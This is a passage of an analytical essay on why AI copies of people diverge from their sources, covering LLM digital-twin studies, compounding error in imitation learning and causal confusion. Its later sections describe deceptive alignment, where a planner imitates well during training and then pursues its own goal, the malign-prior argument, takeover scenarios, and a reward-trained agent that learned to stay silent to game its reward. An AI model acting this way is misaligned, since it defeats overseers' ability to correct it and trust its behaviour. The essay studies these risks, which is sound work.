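The record in that research was the participants' answers to questionnaires. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) used a record closer to Ruth's, made up of what people had written for others to read. They gave four language models the Facebook posts of 125 users, an average of 867 words each, and asked the models to fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as the writer would. The questionnaire scores each of five traits, such as extraversion, from 1 to 5. The researchers then compared the models' scores with the users'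 real ones.

The models' average error was often low, with or without the posts. On openness to experience, Gemma, a small open model, missed by 0.49 points with the posts and by 0.47 without them. A score drawn at random from those of the general population missed by 0.68. However, a guess can beat a random draw without using any knowledge of the individual. If the scores follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error about 29% smaller than drawing at random.

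The posts seemed to help GPT-4, the strongest of the four models, whose error on openness fell from 0.58 to 0.50. But when Di Cursi and colleagues divided the users by their real scores, its error was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The median user scored 4.25 out of 5, so a model that makes everybody sound open-minded will be right about most users but badly wrong about the unusual ones, for whom a personal copy would be most useful.

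The posts helped in some other cases. They cut Llama 3.1's error on agreeableness from 1.33 to 0.68 when the model answered the whole questionnaire at once. But such gains were inconsistent, and the answers for people with very high or low scores often shifted towards the average.

Part of the problem is that models struggle to use information even when they have it. In another test, Di Cursi and colleagues gave the models the user's real trait scores instead of the posts. Only GPT-4 turned the scores into convincing answers at both ends of the scale, and it did so most clearly for just two traits, extraversion and neuroticism. The team expects that newer models may do better, since GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other three models are small.

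### More data or better data

Giving a copy more information about its source has had mixed results. Suchecki and Florès report an analysis of the same panel that Peng and colleagues used. Twins scored 0.765 for accuracy with demographic facts alone and 0.757 with 500 of the person's own answers. A few profile variables also predicted the twins' answers better than they predicted the people's. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) found that a richer description of the person helped some language models and hurt others. When Di Cursi and colleagues gave GPT-4 the six longest collections of posts in pieces, its errors did not fall steadily as it read more.

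However, Suchecki and Florès cite a 2024 experiment by J. S. Park and colleagues in which copies built from two-hour interviews predicted survey answers better than copies built from demographic facts. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), which used data from a German household survey, found that the benefit depended on the question. Going from basic demographics to the full record raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points on questions the model had usually got wrong without any personal data, but by only 2.2 points on easy ones. Easy questions leave less room for improvement, but the result also suggests that average accuracy hardly moves because the common answer is already right on many questions, and the record can help only where the person's answer differs from it.

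Even 500 of a person's answers can be little help in predicting the next one, because much of what makes people's answers distinctive is specific to a single question. Ahn and colleagues measured how far people's answers to 49 questions, given on two occasions, differed from the average answer to each question. About 55% of this variation was stable but specific to one person on one question, only 6% came from a person's general tendency to answer high or low, and the rest was noise. A person's earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of the stable, question-specific part, while GPT-4.1-mini, given the person's other answers but not that one, recovered 10%.

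This evidence suggests that asking Ruth about television would predict whether she'll go on it much better than knowing she is generally cautious. If she is still available, the paper should ask her the questions that her copy is likely to face and her columns don't cover. The model can't supply the answers itself. When Turchin asked his copy to predict a new fact about him, it gave plausible but generic answers.

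Organising the record better may also help a little. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) describes a scheme that sorts a person's answers into three profiles covering their background, how they approach decisions, and what they value. Twins that received these profiles were modestly more accurate than twins that received the raw answers. On one of the two language models tested, they were also more accurate overall than twins that received an unstructured summary of the same length, so the benefit doesn't come only from shortening the record. Peng and colleagues, by contrast, found that a summary about a tenth as long as the full record performed very similarly to the full record.

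### Admitting uncertainty

A copy could also leave some gaps open and report that it doesn't know. A newspaper could easily accommodate this by passing the letter about the collapsed bank to a human columnist. Two of the projects above included such an option. Turchin and Sitelew told the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 10, but don't report testing whether answers it rated 9 were right more often than those it rated 4. Di Cursi and colleagues allowed their models to answer "NA" when a user's posts were too uninformative, but don't report how often the models did so or whether this made the remaining answers more accurate.

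The copy's warning should be separate from its imitation of the source. If Ruth bluffed when she didn't know something, a faithful copy would bluff too. Turchin and Sitelew distinguish the simulated person from the AI running the simulation, which may know much more. That AI could write the letter in Ruth's confident voice and tell the editor in an attached note that she never wrote about bank failures.

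Such a note is only as reliable as the prior it uses. With the Beta(8,2) prior, the copy would report after two refusals that Ruth's true rate of acceptance could be anywhere from 44% to 87%, which is a useful warning. Suppose the builder had instead used Beta(800,200), which has the same average but counts as a thousand earlier invitations. After the same two refusals, the copy would put her probability of accepting at 80%, with a range of 78% to 82%. That range would be about as narrow as the one that 200 real refusals produced, even though it was based on only two.

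The newspaper could check the confidence ratings by withholding some of Ruth's old columns from the copy, asking it to answer the letters, and counting how often its advice agreed with hers at each level of confidence. The editor could ignore the ratings if they failed this test, and trust them for letters like those in the archive if they passed. Even then, the test wouldn't show whether the rating for the collapsed bank was reliable.

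## Divergence that grows once the copy acts

A test on withheld columns uses letters that readers sent to Ruth, but once the copy takes over, its own advice affects which letters arrive next. Suppose Ruth always told readers to put a family loan in writing, and one day the copy leaves this out. A year later the reader writes back that her brother-in-law claims the money was a gift. Ruth's archive has no letter like this one, since her readers had contracts. The copy's mistake has put it out of distribution, where it is more likely to make another mistake, which may lead to an even stranger letter.

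Researchers call this compounding error, and it can make a copy that scores very well on the source's record do badly in use. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers imitation learning for robots, notes that success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations the copy meets when it acts.

### Ross and Bagnell's bound

Suppose the copy exchanges T letters with one reader. On letters of the kind Ruth would have received, it makes a mistake with an average probability of e, where a mistake is a reply that Ruth would not have given. Assume for now that she would always answer the same letter in the same way. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the copy's expected number of mistakes can be as high as eT². The reasoning goes as follows:

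1. Until its first mistake, the copy receives the letters Ruth would have received, so its chance of making a first mistake somewhere in the correspondence is at most e × T.
2. After that mistake, in the worst case, every remaining reply is wrong. This adds up to at most T mistakes.
3. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most eT × T = eT².

With e = 0.001 and T = 100, the limit is 10 mistakes. A copy reaches it if all its errors on Ruth's letters fall on the opening letter, which gives it a 10% chance of getting that letter wrong, and if it never recovers from a mistake. If the risk is instead the same on every letter, the expected number of mistakes is 4.9. About 90% of correspondences then contain no mistakes and the rest contain about 51 each, so an editor who read only a few might well conclude that the copy was perfect.

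Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The builder trains a copy on the archive and lets it answer letters for a while. Ruth then reads the letters that arrived, including those provoked by the copy's mistakes, and writes down what she would have replied. The builder adds her replies to the record, retrains the copy on all of it, and repeats the process. The record now shows what Ruth would do about the disputed loan. If the final copy errs with probability e in the situations it brings about, its expected number of mistakes is only eT.

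| Letters (T), with e = 0.001 | Limit without correction (eT²) | Same risk on every letter, no recovery | With Ruth's corrections (eT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

The comparison favours DAgger somewhat, because e is measured on different letters in each case. A copy trained with DAgger has to handle both Ruth's usual letters and the strange ones, so its error rate may be higher than 0.001.

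The eT limit also applies to the number of mistakes, not the harm they do. To limit harm, Ross and colleagues multiply eT by u, the most extra harm that one wrong act can do if the source takes over immediately afterwards. If Ruth could correct the mistake with one more letter, u is small. If the reader has already sent her savings to a swindler, Ruth can do little, and u may be as large as T, which gives the eT² limit again.

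DAgger outperformed earlier methods at a kart-racing game and at Super Mario Bros. But it needs a source who can answer repeated rounds of questions. Ruth might agree to this in retirement. Igor Kiriluk's friends can't use it because he died before they began making his copy.

### When the penalty disappears

The quadratic penalty is often avoidable, even with only a record of the source's behavior. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, compare whole histories instead of single acts. The copy and the source are in identical situations until they first disagree, so the probability p that they ever disagree is the same whether one follows the source's history and asks what the copy would do at each step, or follows the copy's history and asks what the source would do. The record contains information about p, and the expected number of mistakes over T steps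 is at most pT.

In the older argument, p could be as large as eT, so it grew with the length of the correspondence. Foster and colleagues prove that p need not grow with length if four conditions hold:

- The source always does the same thing in the same situation.
- The learner is able to represent the source's policy exactly.
- The learner uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do.
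- Training uses log loss, the usual penalty, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to each recorded act.

The limit on p then depends on the number of complete runs in the record, not on their length. Doubling the length of the correspondence doubles the limit on mistakes instead of quadrupling it.

Their experiments support this. They trained imitators of a simulated walking figure and of a program that plays an Atari game, and the gap between the imitators' scores and the experts' did not grow significantly with the length of the run. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences required a more complex policy. However, each imitator had the same neural network design as its expert, which guaranteed that the second condition held.

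Ruth does not meet the first condition, because she accepts the magazine's offer only 70% of the time. Foster and colleagues prove that when a source acts partly by chance and every step can add to the harm, the number of recorded runs needed can grow with the square of the run length. Corrections from the source do not help in the worst case. The growth is linear again if no single act can change the eventual outcome much.

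A copy of Ruth probably fails the second condition too, because no possible setting of a language model is likely to match her policy exactly, a problem called misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) show in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that ordinary training can then choose a much worse model than the best one available. In their measure of distance between whole histories, the gap can grow in proportion to length. If the best available model were at a distance of 0.0001, ordinary training on 100-step histories could produce one at about 0.01, up to a constant factor.

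The record contains enough information to avoid this, but the known method for extracting it takes too much computation to be practical. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that no method that adds up a separate penalty for each step, as DAgger-like methods do, can avoid the problem in general.

Some experimental evidence indicates that misspecification matters more than a shortage of data. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) describes learners that controlled simulated bodies while seeing only part of the bodies' state. The shortfall grew strongly with run length for learners trained on records alone, and less for those trained with DAgger. The paper suggests that misspecification may be the more fundamental cause, because earlier experiments with learners that could represent their experts found little such growth.

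### When it gets worse

The newspaper might want a copy of Ruth without her lapses of attention. Suppose she has a 5% chance of a lapse at each step. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of recorded runs a learner needs can then grow exponentially with their length, even if the builder knows how often she lapses. It grows at roughly the same rate as the average number of runs it takes to get one without a lapse, which is 169 for runs of 100 steps and about 28,500 for runs of 200.

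If the learner can ask Ruth what she would do in the situations it reaches, the number grows only polynomially, even though her answers also contain lapses. A newspaper that is willing to copy her lapses too avoids this problem, because the lapses are then part of the policy it wants.

An emulation that writes letters chooses discrete words, but one with a body also has to control continuous movements. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can then grow exponentially even in a stable system, where disturbances die out on their own. The copy's own attempts at control cause this growth, unlike the growth in a chaotic brain. Suppose a deviation of one millimetre would shrink by 10% at each step if the copy did nothing, but the copy's corrections make it grow by 10% instead. After 100 steps, the deviation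 would be nearly 14 metres.

A copy can make such bad corrections because the record doesn't show how the world responds to acts the source never took. In Simchowitz and colleagues' proof, the learner's data fit two possible worlds equally well, and corrections that steady it in one destabilise it in the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the source. In their simulation of such a task, a controller that did nothing eventually outperformed all the learned ones.

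The proof applies only to copies whose response changes smoothly with the situation and involves either no chance or a fixed amount of noise. It does not cover some popular robotics methods, such as committing to several movements at a time, which reduced the errors in the simulation. Even simple imitation works with little compounding of errors if the source's demonstrations cover a wide enough range of possible situations. A slightly unsteady demonstrator may therefore be a better source than a perfect one, because the record shows how she recovers from mistakes.

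### Mistaking effects for causes

A copy can also fail because it has learned to respond to the wrong thing. Suppose that whenever Ruth recommended a lawyer, her secretary stapled a leaflet about legal fees to the reader's letter before filing it. A copy trained on scans of the files could learn to recommend a lawyer whenever it sees a leaflet. It would do very well on letters from the same files that were held back from training. But new letters arrive without leaflets, so it would never recommend a lawyer.

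de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, call this causal misidentification. Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. An imitator that can see the dashboard may learn to brake only when the light is on, while one that can't see it has to learn to watch for pedestrians.

Extra information can therefore make a copy worse. De Haan and colleagues report an experiment by Wang and colleagues that compared two imitators in a realistic driving game, only one of which received the car's recent path. That imitator better predicted driving that was withheld from training, but it covered only about half the distance (145 against 269) and had more collisions on average (6.5 against 3.4), although the collision counts varied widely.

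This probably happens because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so an imitator can predict well by repeating the last action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. A copy of Ruth that sees its own previous replies could fall into the same habit.

A builder can expose the error by changing one feature of the situation and asking the source what she would do. If Ruth gives the same advice with and without the leaflet, the leaflet was not her reason. De Haan and colleagues automate this by training one network to act on any chosen subset of the available features. They then query the expert in situations where the resulting policies disagree most. In their tests, this took far fewer queries than DAgger. When no expert is available, they run the policies and see which score best. For Ruth's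 copy, that would require a way to score advice, and some people would receive bad advice during the test.

### Acting without the source's information

Sometimes the source's real reason is missing from the record. Suppose Ruth telephoned every reader who asked about borrowing, but never mentioned the calls in print. She recommended a loan to the half who had steady jobs and advised the rest against one. The copy can't make calls, so the best it can learn from the archive is to recommend a loan to half of the readers at random. It recommends loans as often as Ruth did, but half of the readers it recommends them to don't have steady jobs.

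*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains why the next exchange can be worse. In the archive, Ruth recommended loans only to readers with steady jobs. If the copy treats its own recommendation as the same evidence about the reader, it will conclude that this reader has a steady job too, and may then recommend a bigger loan.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. An imitator without that knowledge has to choose at random. Because it has only seen choices that won the prize, it is then certain that it will win, although its real chance is one half.

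In their notation, θ is the hidden fact, a is the act and o is what the agent observes afterwards. An imitator that takes its own act as evidence uses

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The middle factor is appropriate when the expert acts, because the expert's choice depends on θ. It is a mistake when the imitator acts without knowing θ. The correct rule leaves it out:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

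Here "do" marks an act that the agent chose itself. The agent can still learn from the consequences of the act, but not from having performed it. To apply this rule, the builder has to know which facts influenced the source's acts, and those facts may not be in the record. The problem largely disappears if the copy can observe the hidden fact, for example by asking readers whether they have a job.

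Wyeth considers missing context the biggest obstacle to making an imitation proposal work. In a note added to *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, Wyeth requires that the features given to the learner entirely "screen off" the outside world, so that nothing else about the world would help it predict the person's next act. Otherwise the learner must also learn to predict the world, including what readers tell Ruth on the telephone.

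Measurements of Ruth's brain might meet this condition if they are recent, since a telephone call affects her reply only through her brain. But Wyeth also wants to use progressively older measurements as training goes on. The older they are, the more can happen between the measurement and the act, so the builder would have to record everything that reaches Ruth in the meantime.

Wyeth expects this to require a very carefully constructed environment, and does not know how difficult that would be. A forum post, *Just Imitate Humans?*, proposes a similar setup. A group of people live in a house with a computer that shows them pictures, videos and sounds, and the learner predicts what they type. The group as a whole is the source, so their conversations with each other don't count as outside information, but anything they learned from a visitor or by looking out a window would.

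### Drift in long conversations

A digital twin usually reads the whole conversation before each reply, including its own earlier replies. If it treats those replies as evidence about Ruth, a guess it made early on can become part of how it portrays her.

The formula for Ruth's television invitations shows how this could happen. With none of her replies in the record, the copy starts from the prior's eight acceptances in ten. It then answers a long series of invitations and counts each answer as hers. Its chance of accepting the second invitation falls to 8/11 (73%) if it refuses the first, or rises to 9/11 (82%) if it accepts. Later answers change the chance less and less, and the copy settles on a fairly stable rate.

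Copies settle on different rates of accepting invitations. Across many such conversations, the average stays at 80%, but 5% of copies end up below 57% and another 5% above 96%. Each copy would also be as confident of its rate as if Ruth had given all those answers herself, although it has learned nothing new about her.

A builder can prevent this by leaving the copy's answers out of the count, but the copy shouldn't forget them. If it accepts an invitation on Monday, it shouldn't tell the same producer on Tuesday that it never appears on television. It needs to remember what it has promised without treating the promise as a fact about Ruth's tastes. This matters more when memory is permanent. For example, an invented detail that reached the list of current facts in Kiriluk's copy could affect all later conversations.

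This calculation is a simple model of drift, and a language model doesn't use the formula. Ortega and colleagues' example from conversation is also imaginary. In it, a fast-food assistant keeps answering that cheeseburgers are on the menu, however often the customer corrects it to tacos. But Rohatgi and colleagues say it is commonly observed that small errors in generated text build up, so quality falls as the text gets longer.

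To measure drift in a copy of Ruth, a researcher could ask the same set of questions at the start of a conversation and again after 20, 50 and 100 exchanges. Each set should go to a separate branch of the conversation, so that the questions don't influence what follows. In a second version of the conversation, Ruth would write the earlier replies instead of the copy. If the copy drifts only when it reads its own replies, they are the cause. If it drifts in both versions, the cause may be the other person's messages or the length of the text. Ruth should answer the questions at the same points, since people also change their tone and opinions during a long conversation.

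### Changes after copying

Even a perfect copy would begin to differ from its source as soon as the two had different experiences. An emulation of Ruth would have a new body and would probably know it was a copy. People might treat it as a machine, a celebrity or a piece of property. It would learn things that Ruth didn't, while Ruth went on ageing and learning.

Some of the source's desires would also lead to different acts in a copy. Wyeth calls values "indexical" when they refer to the particular person who holds them, and gives the personal example of wanting to spend the next ten thousand years solving mathematical problems, rather than just wanting somebody to solve them. Suppose Ruth wants to grow old in her own house with her husband. Her emulation might want the same thing, but Ruth already has the house and the husband. It could compete with her for them, or find a new life and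 apply the same wish to that. Either would be a large change in behaviour, even if the scan had no errors.

How an emulation is treated could matter even more. Wyeth thinks that torture could turn almost any emulation against its original, and that running one 10,000 times faster than everything around it might drive it insane. Even without such treatment, a one-time upload would tend to drift from its original, so Wyeth notes that it would have to keep studying her to understand her current goals.

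Researchers need to test both Ruth and the copy more than once to distinguish these changes from copying errors. Suppose they use a questionnaire that measures financial caution from 0 to 100.

| | Ruth | Copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before the scan (Ruth), just after the transfer (copy) | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| One year later | 66 | 52 | 14 |

Ruth and the copy were only 2 points apart when tested at the start. During the year, Ruth became 6 points more cautious and the copy became 6 points less cautious, which widened the gap to 14 points. A researcher who tested them only after the year might blame the scan for the whole gap.

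Different experiences may explain only some of those 12 points. The copy may also learn differently than Ruth does, for example because its computer rounds away small changes to its synapses. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the inputs I, the rule f, or both could be responsible. Researchers could measure the effect of experience by starting two copies from the same scan and giving them different experiences. To test the rule, they would have to give Ruth and a copy the same lessons and compare what each learned.

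### When to test

Linssen and Koene argue for giving an emulation its first set of tests directly after the transfer, under well-defined conditions. They expect uploading to be such a radical change that personality, needs, desires and goals could shift. Such shifts would confuse any comparison with the original, particularly on tests of personality or spirituality. An immediate test would mainly measure the effects of the new hardware, before the emulation's view of itself has had much time to change.

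This is good advice, but an early test can't remove every effect of the copy's new situation. If Ruth's copy wakes up in an unfamiliar body and realises what has happened, it may be frightened from the first minute. Fear would probably affect a test of memory or vocabulary less than a questionnaire about the copy's hopes for the future. If the copy scores badly on everything, researchers should find out whether Ruth also scores badly when she is frightened.

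"Directly after" should also mean soon in the copy's own time. At 10,000 times normal speed, the copy would live through a year in about 53 minutes, so testing it even an hour later could be too late. If Ruth takes the same test shortly before the scan, an accurate copy will remember the questions. The researchers would need a second version of equal difficulty, or an estimate of how much people improve when they repeat the test.

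Some copying errors take time to appear, so a test given immediately after copying can miss them. A copy with Ruth's memories but a faulty ability to form new ones might answer a questionnaire about her life perfectly on its first morning. Testing should therefore continue over time and include tasks in which both Ruth and the copy must learn something new.

### When the source would also behave badly

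Even if the copy passes all these tests and always does what Ruth would do, it could still be dangerous, because nobody knows what Ruth would do in extreme circumstances. A commenter on *Just Imitate Humans?*, crediting another user, shminux, warns that humans may not be safe in extreme or unusual situations, and that their imitations would then be unsafe too.

The original poster hopes to run very many imitations at much faster than human speed and use them to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI. That would give them a kind of power no columnist has had, so Ruth's good behaviour over thirty years is weak evidence about how she would use it. If that power would corrupt her, it would also corrupt a faithful copy, and the divergence between them would be zero.

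The poster proposes keeping the imitations' lives as ordinary as possible. The people copied would be happy and earnestly try to follow instructions, the imitations would get tasks that people can do, and human operators would control their incentives. Under those conditions, the poster argues, an imitation would have to be very unlike a human to organise a rebellion against everyone's interests. The builder would also freeze the policy after training to stop new learning from changing it, but the copy then could not learn from experience as its source does.

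These precautions are reasonable for a copy that answers letters, because its work can stay close to Ruth's. They are harder to apply to a copy that polices the world's AI research, which is already an extreme circumstance. Researchers could put Ruth through simulated emergencies to see how she copes, but she would know they weren't real, so the copy might have to face a real emergency before anyone learned what either of them would do.

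## Whether a copy could acquire aims its source lacks

The errors described so far serve no goal, even those that accumulate once the copy acts. Some alignment theorists worry that a copy might depart from its source in ways that serve a goal the source doesn't have.

Suppose Ruth's copy answers 10,000 letters about savings and, choosing among ten banks, sends 100 readers to the wrong one. If the errors are random, each bank gains about ten customers by mistake. If the copy aims to enrich one bank, that bank gains all 100. The error rate is 1% either way, so an editor who only counts mistakes can't tell the two cases apart.

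A lopsided pattern of errors doesn't prove that the copy has a goal. The copy might favour one bank because that bank's advertisements ran beside Ruth's old columns. The editor could test this by forbidding the copy to name the bank. A copy with a habit would recommend some other bank, while a copy with a goal might recommend a broker who sends all his clients to the forbidden bank.

Finding a new route to the same result usually takes planning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search. When training produces a model that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls that model a mesa-optimizer.

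*Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) examines and rejects six arguments that a program trained to imitate people could cause human extinction. Three of them most directly concern how a copy could come to differ from its source.

### Learning to plan from a planner

When Ruth tells a reader to pay off a credit card before saving for a car, she has thought about where each choice leads. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that copying decisions like these could be dangerous:

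1. If a flexible learner that favours simple explanations trains on human decisions, it should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind them, which includes planning.
2. The approximation won't be exactly right.
3. Therefore the learner might carry out planning that doesn't serve human interests. Such planning would probably be dangerous, because money, power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal.

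Krueger gives the example of an AI that learns to plan like a person who plans only a limited time ahead, or wants only a limited amount of something, but doesn't learn the limit. Ruth wants her readers to have enough to retire on. A copy that learned this aim without the limit would keep looking for ways to make them richer. The prior could make this mistake more likely, since "maximise savings" is a shorter rule than "increase savings as far as a sensible columnist would".

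Krueger is very unsure how much this matters. The mistakes may be harmless, and builders could restrict the learner to models that can't plan.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the record of human behavior would count heavily against the stronger planner. An optimal planner might first take over the world to make sure it reaches its goal, and no human has ever behaved like that. A learner able to plan this way should also be able to notice that people don't.

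Suppose, using invented numbers, that the rule for an optimal planner is 20 bits shorter than the rule for Ruth. A standard simplicity prior halves a rule's weight for each extra bit, so the optimal planner starts out about a million times likelier. If each of Ruth's replies is ten times as probable under her own rule as under the planner's, seven replies are enough to make her rule the likelier one.

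A hybrid rule could survive this test, such as one describing a columnist who plans like a human in most contexts but optimally in the few where Ruth's recorded replies happened to be optimal. Cohen and Hutter consider such a rule too cumbersome for a good learner to prefer. They also doubt that a learner would keep a wrong rule just because it is close to the right one, since an advanced learner would probably make the small correction.

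Their reply works best for an ideal learner that weighs every rule against all the data. A neural network adjusts its parameters gradually, and it might learn to plan before it learned the limits on how people plan. It would then be a stronger planner than its source for a while. This would matter only if it could do harm during training, or if the builder stopped training too early.

### Agents inside a hypothesis

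Paul Christiano proposed a stranger argument in 2016. It concerns a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior, which treats every computer program that could have produced the data as a hypothesis and gives shorter programs more weight. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument at length, and Cohen and Hutter restate it in roughly these steps:

1. Imitating a person means predicting what they would do, and a good predictor of a complicated world must take many complicated hypotheses seriously.
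2. Some hypotheses that fit the record describe another universe, where intelligent beings deliberately produce the same data.
3. These beings have a motive. If a predictor relies on a simulation of them, it will repeat whatever they produce next, so a well-timed false output could give them influence over the predictor's world.
4. "Intelligent beings promote their interests" is a simple idea, so a hypothesis built on it may be short enough to get substantial weight.
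5. Therefore, at a critical moment, the predictor may do what the beings want instead of what the person would do.

Such a hypothesis would match every column Ruth wrote but differ from her on one important letter. Adding more of her columns to the archive couldn't reveal the difference, because the hypothesis would match those too.

Cohen and Hutter accept that the hypothesis is coherent but deny that it is simple. The beings would have to decide which data to produce, supposedly by sampling from worlds that are important and easy to exploit. A shorter hypothesis is that the data comes from a random world of that kind, without the beings. It fits the record equally well and involves nobody with a motive to deceive. If describing the beings took 40 extra bits, the hypothesis that includes them would be about a trillion times less likely, although nobody knows the real number.

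Both hypotheses must also specify where in the world the data comes from, such as one columnist's desk. Cohen and Hutter think Christiano's original essay wrongly treats this requirement as an opportunity for the beings, because they would have to meet it too.

Christiano claims only that the argument may be correct for the advanced AI that people will build. Others disagree about whether the beings could understand the predictor well enough to control it. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, a forum discussion, includes the objection that gaining this understanding must take much less computing power than using the prior, and that such a gap may not exist. One reply is that such gaps are common, because algorithms for the same problem differ greatly in efficiency. The dispute is theoretical because it concerns an idealised predictor, and whether it applies to a neural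 network is uncertain.

### Behaving well until training ends

Hubinger and colleagues use the term "deceptive alignment" for a planner that does what training rewards only because training would otherwise change its goal. In their example, a robot makes five runs on a small grid. Training is meant to make it go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B in either of the first two runs, training will replace its goal with A. After those two runs, its goal can no longer change. The robot therefore reaches B three times if it goes to A twice and then switches, but only once if it heads for B immediately.

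Applied to a copy, the argument is as follows:

1. Imitation training might produce a network that contains a planner with a goal of its own.
2. This goal might concern the future beyond the next change to the network's parameters.
3. The planner might work out that training selects for good imitation, and what good imitation requires.
4. It might expect the threat of modification to end, because training will stop or because it can escape.
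5. Therefore it would have a reason to imitate well during training and to pursue its own goal afterwards.

If this happened to Ruth's copy, a perfect score on withheld columns would not be reassuring. Further training might not help either, because once the planner always gives the right answer, training puts little pressure on its goal to change, and the goal could become fixed. Hubinger and colleagues call this crystallization. The alternative is internalization, in which training changes the planner's goal into the intended one. They argue that deceptive alignment is possible and treat its likelihood as a separate question.

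Cohen and Hutter object that the paper's examples come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system to earn rewards, and may not carry over to imitation. They make two further objections:

- Beliefs: the planner exists only because it helps with the current prediction, so it can treat each prediction as a short, self-contained computation. It needs to know about Ruth's world to predict her, but it doesn't need to believe that its own choices affect that world.
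- Parameters: to imitate Ruth, the network needs a part that works out what she would do. During training, all the planner can usefully do is approve that part's output, and a component that always answered "yes" would do this just as well. Training should therefore wear the planner away or put its parameters to better use.

Cohen and Hutter admit that the second objection isn't conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. If the planner and the imitating part share parameters, training can't simply weaken one and leave the other unchanged, though Cohen and Hutter expect training to favour the imitating part over time.

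Their defence also applies only to systems trained purely to imitate. Ruth's newspaper would probably start from a commercial chat model that its developer had already trained with rewards. If that training had produced an unwanted goal, fine-tuning the model on Ruth's columns might not remove it.

### Would seizing power be a bad imitation?

Cohen and Hutter also give a general argument against all such stories. No human has gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. A copy that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell from a human. Since an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate people well, they conclude that anyone who predicts such a disaster needs a very careful argument.

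The claim about extinction is better supported than the claim about control. Ruth's record contains plenty of evidence that she wants her family and readers to stay alive, but nobody's record can show whether they are unwilling to take over the world or merely unable to.

Training can't correct the poor imitation in advance, because the record contains no comparable situation. People could certainly tell a takeover from Ruth's usual behaviour easily, but perhaps only once it was under way.

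*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) makes this gap precise with a proof about an ideal imitator that uses the Solomonoff prior. For every hypothesis about Ruth, the imitator also assigns weight to a variant that behaves identically until some unprecedented event, such as the first bank collapse, and then switches to another policy. If describing the event and the new policy takes 20 extra bits, the variant keeps about a millionth of the original's weight until the event happens.

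Another thirty years of columns wouldn't reduce that share. Some simple events would happen for the first time in those years, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that has never happened grows extraordinarily slowly.

If the imitator merely acts on its predictions, a variant with a millionth of its weight will rarely affect what it does. The danger is greater when developers train the imitator further to earn rewards, as they do with language models. They usually penalise the new agent for moving away from the imitator, as measured by the divergence KL(agent‖imitator). But switching to a policy with a millionth of the imitator's weight adds at most about 14 nats to the total divergence, however long the agent follows that policy.

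An agent can stay close to the copy and still be far from Ruth. Suppose Ruth never recommends a certain swindler, but her copy does so once in 1,000 letters. KL(Ruth‖copy) is only 0.001, which would count as excellent imitation. An agent identical to the copy has a KL(agent‖copy) of 0, but its KL(agent‖Ruth) is infinite because it sometimes makes a recommendation that Ruth never makes.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of this with Mixtral, a language model. Their agent played a teacher, Mixtral supplied the student's lines, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. They limited how far the agent could depart from Mixtral over a whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which earned a middling reward of 0.5 each time. Most of the departure from Mixtral came in the first few exchanges,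 and staying silent after that added little to the total.

With a limit of 10 nats, the agent fell silent less reliably. That limit roughly allows behaviour that Mixtral would produce once in 22,000 conversations, and the researchers doubt that real teachers refuse to respond to their students even that often. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it rated plain Mixtral's teacher above the 10-nat agent's in 85% of pairs and above the 20-nat agent's in 89%.

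This is direct evidence that an imitator can be capable of simple behaviour that its human sources would hardly ever show, and that reward training can find that behaviour. But it comes from only a few training runs, and because the researchers supplied the goal, it isn't evidence that imitation alone gives a copy new aims. Krueger's and Christiano's arguments rest on reasoning about what a learner would find simple, and Hubinger and colleagues' robot is a thought experiment.

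### A million years of research

Whether a copy could acquire new aims matters most for the plan to run copies of trusted people on problems too large for those people to solve. Suppose builders copy an AI safety researcher and run the copy fast enough to do a million years of research in one year. Supporters argue that the copy would be at least as likely to succeed as she would, because it would have her abilities and intentions and far more time.

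Sceptics reply that someone will build a powerful AI by an easier route years before anyone can copy a researcher that accurately. They expect the imperfect copies available sooner to become deadly when scaled up to vast amounts of work. Even an accurate copy might break down under sufficiently complicated procedures, just as the original researcher would.

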